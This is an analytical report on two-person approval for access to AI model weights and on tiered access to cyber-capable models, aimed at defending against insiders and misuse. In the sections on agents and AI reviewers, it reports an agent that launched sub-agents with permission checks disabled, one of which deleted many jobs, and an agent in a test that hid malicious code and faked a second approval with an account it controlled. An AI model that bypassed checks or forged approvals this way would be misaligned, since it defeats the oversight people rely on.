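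By 2024 most Google staff could no longer log in directly to production machines. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still could, with a colleague's approval. Google made this change gradually, first monitoring every login centrally, then introducing narrow tools for common tasks. Its strictest controls apply to what it calls foundational services, where it grants access so rarely that a security team audits each grant.

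An AI developer could copy this for the servers that answer customers, where the work is mostly repeated tasks such as loading a model or restarting a machine. Research is harder because researchers often can't say in advance which operations they will need on the weights. OpenAI writes that it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate. For research, a developer probably has to grant broader access and rely more on isolation and limits on outgoing data.

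### Emergencies

An approval system can break, and if it breaks at night, nobody may be awake to approve a repair. Many organizations therefore keep a "breakglass" route, named after the fire alarm, which bypasses authorization. Barrett and colleagues recommend that only the team responsible for keeping the service running can use it, that someone monitor every use, and that the team test it regularly. Google's route around its network controls should work only from particular rooms with extra physical security.

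Google is stricter with foundational services, where even emergency access needs a colleague's approval. The only exception is a lockout, when nobody can get in through the normal system to repair it. For lockouts, Google keeps login keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs the full session whenever someone uses them. This seems a better model for weights than a general bypass, because an attacker who knows that approval lapses during an outage has a reason to cause one.

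Few emergencies at an AI developer require anyone to copy model weights. A failed service needs a restart or a return to the previous version, and a dangerous flaw in the filters needs a fix or a shutdown. The emergency route can allow these actions and still block copying. A developer can also let one person act alone when the action only reduces access, such as cancelling a stolen login, closing a customer's account or switching a filter back on. Delay can cause harm in those cases, and a colleague can reverse a mistake later.

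Google's teams typically review each other's use of emergency access, for example at a weekly meeting. Repeated use for the same task often means engineers lack a safe tool for it, so reviewers also learn what to build next. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, these reviews become a formality and emergency access becomes routine.

### Automated accounts and AI agents

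Most access to model weights is by programs rather than people. Servers load the weights whenever they start, using a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. The program can't wait for someone to approve each start, so service accounts usually have standing access. In the illustrative calculation, ten such accounts would add 87,600 account-hours a year, more than 36 times the account-hours that remain for the engineers.

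A developer can reduce the number of these accounts and limit what each can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide push begun in April cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it gives no figures. The company also made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Earlier controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

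Barrett and colleagues illustrate how to narrow an account's powers with a program that sends settings files to web servers. If the program logs in to each server with full powers, anyone who takes it over can stop every server or read its data. In a safer design, the program can only deliver files, the server accepts only files signed by a separate system, and an independent limiter controls how many servers change at once. Similarly, a service account for weights should be able to load one named model onto particular servers, but not to list, copy or export other models.

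AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, often work with an employee's permissions, so a grant to one engineer may in practice reach several agents. rud.is recounts a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record.

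Anthropic says controls it has since added would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its later monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An access grant should therefore state whether it extends to agents, and an agent that starts other agents should not be able to give them more permission than the approver saw. Otherwise, the approver would be agreeing to the actions of programs that didn't exist at the time of the request.

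### Code changes that need no access request

An engineer who can change the software that serves a model can bypass the request procedure, because her code runs with the service account's access. Google treats code review as a form of multi-party authorization because nobody can submit a change alone. Review protects the system only if unreviewed code cannot run on the servers. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check that enforces this on Borg, the system that runs the company's software. The check is meant to prevent an employee acting alone from reaching user data, even indirectly. According to Google Cloud, it covers configuration as well as code, and both must go through review and a verifiable build.

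AI developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI requires more than one party to approve code before it is merged into the branch used to deploy its research infrastructure. Automated checks enforce the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure changes, usually several times a day. Anthropic requires engineers to cryptographically sign changes to the repositories that hold weights and security systems, which makes it harder to submit a change under a colleague's name.

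Approval rules can easily overlook configuration changes. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters came from a flag that could be set without requesting access to the weights. A developer that reviews code carefully but lets one person change a setting leaves an easier way around its approval rules.

Reviewing every change slows early development and experiments, so Google allows exceptions to these checks where no sensitive data is involved, and tries to keep less trusted software off the machines that run its critical services. AI research doesn't fit that exception well, because researchers run new, often unreviewed code on their company's most sensitive files. OpenAI blocks outgoing connections from its research environment except to approved destinations, and runs some higher-risk tasks inside an extra layer of isolation. These measures limit where code can send the model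 weights, but they don't detect whether the code is malicious.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

Developers already use AI for parts of these procedures. In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give an employee the access they wanted, while people made the decisions. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude for routine code reviews, including re-checking small updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved.

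By 2026 Anthropic was running its Code Review tool, which uses several AI agents to look for bugs, on nearly every proposed code change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many changes were skimmed rather than read carefully. The share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic doesn't let the tool approve changes, because "that's still a human call". WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) also reports that people remain responsible for approvals. In August Anthropic listed automated review of infrastructure code before it goes live among its controls on internal agents.

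Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026), which is good evidence that its warnings are worth reading. That figure doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed. The tool also looks mostly for bugs, whereas an approver has to consider whether a colleague is lying about the purpose of a request. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. Some commenters thought this impractical for teams with many changes, but it would be trivial for a few hundred requests for model weights a year.

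An AI reviewer can read every line of a change, is available at night, and faces no career risk from refusing an impatient senior manager. But an attacker who finds wording that persuades it can reuse that wording, and if the same model wrote the change, it may miss a fault for the same reason it introduced it. Requiring its approval also deters insiders less than requiring a colleague's. An insider who asks a colleague for help risks being reported, while probing a model may carry less risk unless the developer logs and reviews the attempts.

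An AI agent can also fake the second approver. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and their usual safeguards removed. In the most serious case, according to rud.is, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an outside software project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. A rule that only counts accounts would have accepted this. The approval system has to confirm that the two accounts belong to different people, and giving each approver a physical key helps with that.

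For access to weights, it is sensible at present to let an AI reviewer object to a request but not approve it. A second person would have to approve each request, and a warning from the model would put the request on hold until someone other than that approver had reviewed it. Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, suggests that the hold should be hard to dismiss. Its human reviewers sometimes treated correct automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The warning would add little if the approver who received it could also clear it.

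## How well a second approver works

AI companies have published little evidence on how often a second approver stops a bad request. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their approval procedures, but not how many requests their approvers refuse or how often they approve a bad request planted as a test. The available measurements come from laboratory bribery games, observations of nurses checking medicines, audits of a US intelligence agency, and an investigation of a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. Each applies only partly to AI companies.

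### The chance that a bad request passes

If an approver spots a bad request with probability d, the request passes with probability 1 − d. If d is 0.9, one bad request in ten gets through.

Repeated attempts quickly raise an attacker's chance of approval. If approvers judge each attempt afresh and refuse it with probability d, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is 1 − dⁿ, which for d = 0.9 is 65% after ten. Refusals therefore need consequences. If each refusal leads, with probability r, to an inquiry that stops the attacker, the attacker's overall chance of success is (1 − d) + d(1 − r)(1 − d) + … = (1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − r)). With no inquiries, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. For d = 0.9, the chance falls to 18% if half of all refusals lead to an effective inquiry, and to 10% if all of them do.

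Even when the system assigns approvers at random, a bad request can get through because the approver is an accomplice or because an honest approver misses it. Suppose 50 employees can approve access to the weights, including the requester and one accomplice. The system picks the accomplice about 2% of the time. If an honest approver misses a bad request 10% of the time, the total chance that the request is approved is 1/49 + (48/49 × 0.1), or about 12%.

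| Arrangement (illustrative: 50 staff, one accomplice, d = 0.9 unless stated) | Chance that one bad request passes |
|---|---|
| The requester chooses the approver | 100% |
| The system assigns one approver at random | 12% |
| The same, with a more careful approver (d = 0.99) | 3% |
| The system assigns two approvers, who judge separately | 1.4% |
| The system assigns two approvers, and the second always follows the first | 12% |

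Once the system assigns approvers at random, most of the remaining risk comes from honest approvers who miss something. Accomplices account for more of the risk only when d is above about 0.98.

Nobody has published an estimate of d, the probability that a second approver detects a malicious request, for access to model weights, and it must vary with the attack. An approver who phones a colleague to ask about an odd request will probably expose a thief using the colleague's login. The call does little if the colleague is the attacker, because they have a real task and a good explanation.

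### Collusion

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle as a defence against bribery. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One participant, playing a firm, could send money to another, playing an official. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and either return the favour or do nothing. Returning the favour cost the official a little, earned the firm more, and took a larger sum from bystanders, who were other participants in most sessions and the charity Doctors Without Borders in the rest. The same people played together for ten rounds. In half the sessions, two officials decided jointly, and the favour went through only if both agreed.

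Adding a second official made corruption more common. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each independently agreed a quarter of the time, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases.

The two officials in a pair could influence each other, though. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again, and if they still disagreed they could exchange messages for a minute. An official who held out could always block the deal, but many gave way. Pairs that began by disagreeing ended up returning the favour 73% of the time when each got the full bribe, and 53% of the time when they split it. Almost all the extra corruption came from these pairs. Both officials chose to return the favour at the outset in only 22–24% of deals, close to the rate for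 a single official. The messages were mostly about how to earn more from the firm, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

Other experiments have found that the rule can reduce corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people to agree before paying a bribe, rather than before accepting one. They found no effect when participants played once, but fewer bribes when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when they added a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would take.

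One difference between these studies is that the two people could talk in Munich but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, isolated this difference in an experiment with 177 participants. Two officials received the same bribe offer, and in some sessions they could chat for 30 seconds before answering. Individual officials accepted about as often without the chat (50%) as with it (52%), but both officials accepted 25% of bribes without the chat and 41% with it. Independent decisions at a 50% acceptance rate would produce the 25% figure, whereas the officials who chatted tended to match their answers.

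The study was small, rewarded participants with snacks, and represented harm to society by having Horten tear up blank sheets of paper, so its exact numbers are weak evidence. But the pattern matches Schikora's, so an approver who has doubts about a request for access to model weights should be able to refuse it without having to argue with the requester. If the requester objects, a third person can decide.

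The laboratory games probably overstate how easily two employees would collude. In Munich and Passau, the offer reached both officials automatically, and neither could report it. A thief inside an AI company has to approach a colleague, who may report it to the security team. Suppose only one of 49 colleagues would help, the thief doesn't know which, and each of the others has a one in ten chance of reporting the approach. The thief would then have about a 20% chance of finding the accomplice before being reported. The Munich pairs also had ten rounds to build a profitable relationship, while someone stealing model weights may need only one approval. The pairs' behaviour is a better guide to colleagues who have approved each other's requests for years and stopped asking questions.

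Better-organized attackers could use a go-between like Fan and colleagues'. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited two employees separately can introduce them, so neither has to risk approaching a stranger. Randomly assigning approvers still helps, because the service can't make the system pick its second recruit.

### Two people, one source of information

Employees who would never collude can still fail to check each other. Hospitals have long required two nurses to check medicines for children. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

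Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But in 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 doses (1%) were checked independently. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. So few doses went without a check that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

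The policy left the other 1,577 doses to the nurses' judgement, and they chose to double-check 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. Because the nurses chose which doses to check, the checking may not have caused the difference. Still, a nurse who asks for a check by choice probably wants a second opinion, and may take the check more seriously than a nurse who is following a policy.

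The rest of the medical evidence is inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking is better than single-checking. Most of the reviewed studies did not define independent checking or measure whether staff did it.

The error rates from nursing don't transfer to access requests, because nurses make honest mistakes while a dishonest engineer sets out to deceive. The finding about priming does transfer, since an approver who reads the engineer's reason and then decides whether it sounds right is doing a primed check. For an independent check, the approver would open the ticket first, work out what access the fault requires, and only then compare that with the request. This takes longer, so a developer would have to give approvers time for it.

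The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was a far more expensive failure of the same kind. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to a North Korean group. Bybit required several employees to sign any transfer out of its offline storage. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers had compromised a developer at the outside supplier of Bybit's signing software and altered what the software displayed to Bybit. The employees signed what appeared to be a routine transfer to the right destination, but the money went to the thieves.

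The employees could also have checked the transaction on the separate hardware device they used to sign, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they approved it without verifying its full details there. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, judged that the signers had probably relied on a single display. It recommended that signers use a second, separate workstation to check what they are signing.

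Adding approvers does not stop an attacker who controls the display they all use. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling that display, and each approver otherwise has an independent 90% chance of spotting a bad request. With k approvers, the chance that the request passes is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.1ᵏ). That is 12% with one approver, 3% with two and 2.1% with three, and it never falls below 2%. A developer that already has two approvers therefore gains more from adding a second source of information than from adding a third approver.

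In the same way, an attacker who controlled the service that shows requests to approvers could get one to agree to what looked like a harmless inspection and unknowingly authorize a copy of the model weights. Google's use of a phone to confirm risky commands helps prevent this, provided the phone gets its information from the system that will carry out the command and not from the page the approver has just read. Bybit also had no chance to stop the transfer once its employees had signed. The Wilson Center suggests a delay on large withdrawals, which would have given the company time to notice. A developer could also delay any request to move a whole model, because such requests are rare and seldom urgent.

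### Gaps around the rule

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a strong reason to make a two-person rule work. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 security measures, including a requirement that two people be involved in access to its data centres and machine rooms. The director ordered the measures completed by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had finished 34.

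Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had implemented its privileged-access measures. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covered seven of them and has since been released in redacted form. Auditors visited four sites and concluded that the agency had implemented two of the measures, partly implemented two more, and not effectively implemented the other three.

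Two-person access was one of the partial successes. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter the rooms, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found unlocked server racks inside them at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. A visitor with permission to work on one machine could therefore have reached others.

The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with administrators' powers, who can often avoid a second approver. Before the leak it did not know how many there were. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. In 2013 it withdrew the powers of some users and made them apply again with a justification. It reported the result as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. Much the same happened with the staff authorized to move data on removable media. The auditors asked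 for procedures to make approvers apply consistent standards when granting either kind of access, and judged that the agency's reply included too few specific actions.

The NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access in data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) listed the same shortcoming more than eight years after the Snowden leak.

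An AI developer has some advantages over the NSA. Its systems can block a request until a second person approves it, whereas a two-person rule for machine rooms depends on people locking doors and racks. It also has fewer places to protect if it limits the number of copies of its weights. But its cloud hosts have machine rooms too, and a frontier developer may be growing faster than the NSA was in 2013, so its count of privileged accounts can go out of date sooner. The auditors checked whether the controls were in place and did not try to estimate how many thefts the controls had prevented.

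The NSA's experience suggests that a developer should judge its two-person rule partly by how many ways people can get around it. These include accounts with standing access and vendor environments like the one that let outsiders reach Mythos Preview without an approver.

### Conditions for a useful check

A second approver is most useful when they judge independently of the requester, see information the requester can't alter, have few enough requests to read each one properly, and control the only means of access.

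Approvers take their own doubts less seriously as the number of requests grows. Suppose a developer handles 600 requests a year, one of them bad, and approvers question 2% of the honest ones. They will raise about 12 false alarms a year, and any given alarm has about a 7% chance of being the real one. If researchers need daily access and requests rise to 9,200, questioning the same 2% produces about 184 false alarms, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. At that rate, approvers will learn to stop questioning requests. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which suggests that even good warnings can be disregarded in this way.

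Checks also take time. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes for each double-check on hospital wards. At that rate, 600 requests would take 64 hours a year, which a team of approvers could easily absorb, and 9,200 requests would take about 980 hours, roughly half of one person's working year. The total would be higher if approvers had to open each ticket and work out the necessary access themselves.

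A developer could estimate d by planting bad requests and counting how many its approvers catch. If they catch all 30 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300, which is half the number of real requests in a year (600). Planting even a few dozen would still show whether approvers were reading the requests at all, and would give them a reason to expect a bad one now and then. The test requests should resemble a real insider's, with a plausible ticket and an ordinary tone, because approvers will easily catch crude ones.

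### The case for keeping the control

Defenders of two-party authorization can accept most of this and still argue that having no second approver is worse, because an attacker then needs to compromise only one person. Suppose 50 engineers can reach the weights, and each has an independent 5% chance of being bribed or having a login stolen over some period. The chance that the attacker compromises at least one of them is 92%. Now add a second approver who, if honest, spots 90% of bad requests. If the attacker can choose the approver, the chance of a successful theft is still about 74%, mostly because an attacker who has compromised two people can have one approve the other. If the approver is assigned at random, the attacker's chance on a single attempt is about 12%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from preventing the attacker from choosing the approver.

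The Bybit theft partly supports the case for a second approver. Because stealing one employee's signing key would not have been enough, the thieves had to break into a supplier, learn how Bybit's transfers worked, build a false display that targeted Bybit and wait for a transfer. Such an attack takes skill and time, and gives the target more chances to notice. That would deter an ordinary criminal, but it did not deter a state-backed group pursuing $1.5 billion, and the weights of a frontier model could attract the same kind of attacker.

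In its reply to the auditors, the NSA argued that no single measure could eliminate the threat, that it relied on layers of defence, and that together the measures had significantly reduced its risk. The auditors agreed that nobody can eliminate insider risk, but they didn't accept this as a reason to leave the measures unfinished. A layered defence is also harder to assess from outside, because a weakness in one layer matters less if another would catch the attacker. In the NSA's case, the auditors found that its monitoring of administrators was incomplete as well.

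Defenders also value the record that each approval leaves, because approvers who know they may be questioned later have a reason to take care. A record does less to undo the harm. The FBI identified the group behind the Bybit theft within days, and investigators could follow the stolen currency on a public ledger. But by 20 March, according to the company's chief executive, the thieves had converted 86% of it into Bitcoin, which is harder to trace. A thief who copied model weights would leave investigators even less to follow, since the copy could sit on a private server and never move again.

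## Setting levels of customer access

Customers never get access to the model's weights, so the developer decides which of the model's abilities anyone may use, which require a verified identity, and which require approval under a trusted access program. It decides this before vetting customers, because how much checking makes sense depends on which abilities the customer would get.

### Which abilities to restrict

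A developer has no reason to restrict an ability its model lacks. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed that developers first test whether a model could give significant help in causing severe harm, and add access restrictions and other protections once it could. They then recommended working out who might cause harm and how, known as threat modelling, and weighing the drawbacks of access against its benefits.

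Suppose each honest user of an ability gains a benefit *b*, each malicious user does extra harm *h*, and there are *m* malicious users for every honest one. Opening access to the ability does more good than harm when *b* > *mh*. Vetting lowers *m*. If the checks turn away 90% of malicious applicants and admit 90% of honest ones, *m* falls by a factor of nine.

| Ability (illustrative numbers) | Harm per malicious user, relative to benefit per honest user | Open to everyone: 1 malicious user per 200 honest | After vetting: 1 per 1,800 |
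|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining and patching a known software flaw | 10 times | Worth it | Worth it |
| Writing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in | 1,000 times | Not worth it | Worth it |
| Attacking the controls of a power grid | 100,000 times | Not worth it | Not worth it |

A second, independent check as good as the first would bring the ratio in the last row to only 1 in 16,200. For abilities like that, a developer also has to limit the harm each malicious user could do, for example by admitting few people, monitoring them closely and still blocking the worst actions. The ratio may also be worse than the table assumes, since attackers have the most reason to apply for access to the strongest abilities.

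Decisions about access should weigh the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do without it. OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including some whose weights anyone can download. In that case, restricting one company's model would delay attackers more than it would stop them, and OpenAI said it aimed to get the abilities to defenders first. Access can also have large benefits. Members of Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

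### Identity and purpose

Google DeepMind's researchers divided the access decision into two policies. A use-case policy sets out which purposes justify access to a dual-use ability, meaning one useful for both defence and attack. Customers could submit a statement of intended use for review, as many universities require of scientists whose research could be misused. A user policy covers who the customer is and whether to trust them. The researchers suggested checking government ID, lists of known terrorists, press coverage and the customer's past queries. They drew on the rules for banks and on US guidance that companies selling synthetic genes should confirm that a buyer is a legitimate scientist.

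An identity check doesn't show what a customer intends, and often the request doesn't either. OpenAI gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer planning to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it. In August 2026 the company used one of its models to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Together, the flaws let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, but an attacker could have had the same conversation with the model and kept the flaws secret.

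If the developer asks customers why they want access, it can limit access to what that purpose requires. A hospital's security team needs help analysing malware but probably doesn't need help writing it, however well the developer has verified the team's identity. The developer can also compare a customer's later requests with the stated purpose, which it can't do with an identity check alone.

Anyone can invent a stated purpose, so it helps to verify the customer's name too, because a named person can lose a job or face prosecution for lying. Together, the two checks still work best against attackers of modest skill. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to control how people use finished models and found that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use. That readiness held only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running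 the model cooperated. Ansari also notes that customer checks designed for large computing contracts fit poorly with ordinary model use, where software may generate huge numbers of small requests. Knowing who owns an account doesn't establish who, or what program, wrote a particular request.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic at first gave the model to only some customers. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing Mythos-class abilities more widely required safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. With its next model, Anthropic switched to releasing the same weights in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

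The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers can get Mythos 5.2 only through a verification program for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. Ordinary customers use Fable 5.2, which seems to perform almost as well outside the restricted fields. On a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

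This arrangement resembles one that Google DeepMind researchers had described, in which everyone can use a model and the system checks for permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use ability. Anthropic often answers such a request with a weaker model instead of refusing it. For instance, SecurityWeek reported that when the filters on Claude Opus 5 stopped a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 handled it in Anthropic's own apps.

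The abilities open to general users have changed over time. General users of Opus 5 could search source code for flaws but not scan compiled programs, carry out penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) or generate exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Fable users could now look for vulnerabilities too, though not develop exploits for them. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described an update that cut requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly to help with everyday health and education questions.

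### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level. It was free, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it as a way for professionals to continue legitimate dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet, the company's less powerful lines of models. In August, the company announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the program would expand and that access to Mythos-class models would follow. On 6 October, it merged the program with Project Glasswing and introduced three tiers, which *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

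| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

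Customers outside the program can still use Claude to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. Each higher tier requires more evidence about the applicant, and the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

Anthropic tries to keep the top tier small by judging applicants on their work rather than their organization's importance. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a company, and applicants have to show which activities they can't carry out under Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members, however, moved to Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used, so some may have the broadest permissions because they joined early rather than because their work requires them. The limit on users partly addresses a problem with Mythos Preview, which thousands of employees at the participating companies could probably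 access.

Purpose also determines whose systems a customer may work on. Approval covers work on an organization's own code and infrastructure, and independent bug hunting within the rules of the program that pays for it. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service, and its staff must operate the model and review the results before the client receives them. Anthropic will also approve products for defensive work if the product's customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, because one approved company could then pass its permissions to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

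### Testing whether the tiers differ

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security reported that the model attempted each of ten challenges five times, with the safeguards set for each level of access.

| Access | Trials the safeguards blocked | Trials the model completed |
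|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards differ by tier. Under Red Team Access they seem to have had no effect on these tasks, since the model completed 68% of trials and Anthropic reports 67.6% without any safeguards. The 16 failures therefore reflect the model's limits and not the filters.

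The result for Defense Access is less precise. Four successes in 50 trials is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 19%, and the uncertainty is even larger because five trials of the same challenge are not independent. If the rate were 8% and each attempt independent, someone who tried nine times would have a better than even chance of completing an operation, but the blocked attempts would leave a trail that the developer could act on. Because the safeguards blocked operations "at some point", the result also doesn't show how much of each operation the model had finished by then.

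The test doesn't measure whether the right people hold each tier. An attacker who obtained Red Team Access would get the same 34 successes as a penetration tester. Measuring that risk would require counting how many malicious applicants pass vetting and how many approved accounts are later misused. The test does show why vetting matters, because on these tasks almost all of the difference between a stranger's results and a red team's comes from a decision about the account.

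### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, as a pilot based on identity and trust. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate invitation-only program. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a later version with three levels. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorized offensive work such as exploit development.

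In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, which it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI decides based on identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

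Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI's safeguards depend on both the tier and the model. OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for both Blue and Red customers. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it reduces them only for Red customers, and Blue customers get the standard safeguards. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which makes it in effect a third tier. OpenAI plans to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, so here too access to a new model's abilities starts out restricted and widens later.

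OpenAI compared its tiers by measuring how often a model completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue removed the filters that run alongside the model, so the refusals trained into the model must have stopped nearly all the remaining requests. To get past those refusals, OpenAI trained a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available under Red and completed 95.0% of the requests.

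OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted responses to requests and Anthropic counted finished operations. Both sets of figures suggest, though, that the companies' lower tiers withhold most offensive help. Customers who do defensive work may lose little as a result, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored better than the specialized model in an OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

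### Google's Fairwind Program

Google first relied on restricting the tool through which customers used its model. In July 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, and only inside CodeMender, its agent for finding and repairing flaws. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said this made it easy to allow defensive functions and disable other cyber activity, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI to Find and Fix Software* (2026). Customers who can ask only for repairs have fewer ways to misuse a model than those who can type anything, but the limit also makes the model less useful to penetration testers, who need to improvise.

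Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited program for governments and trusted partners. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported more than 650 partners, with priority for government agencies, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may perform dual-use tasks such as authorized threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams.

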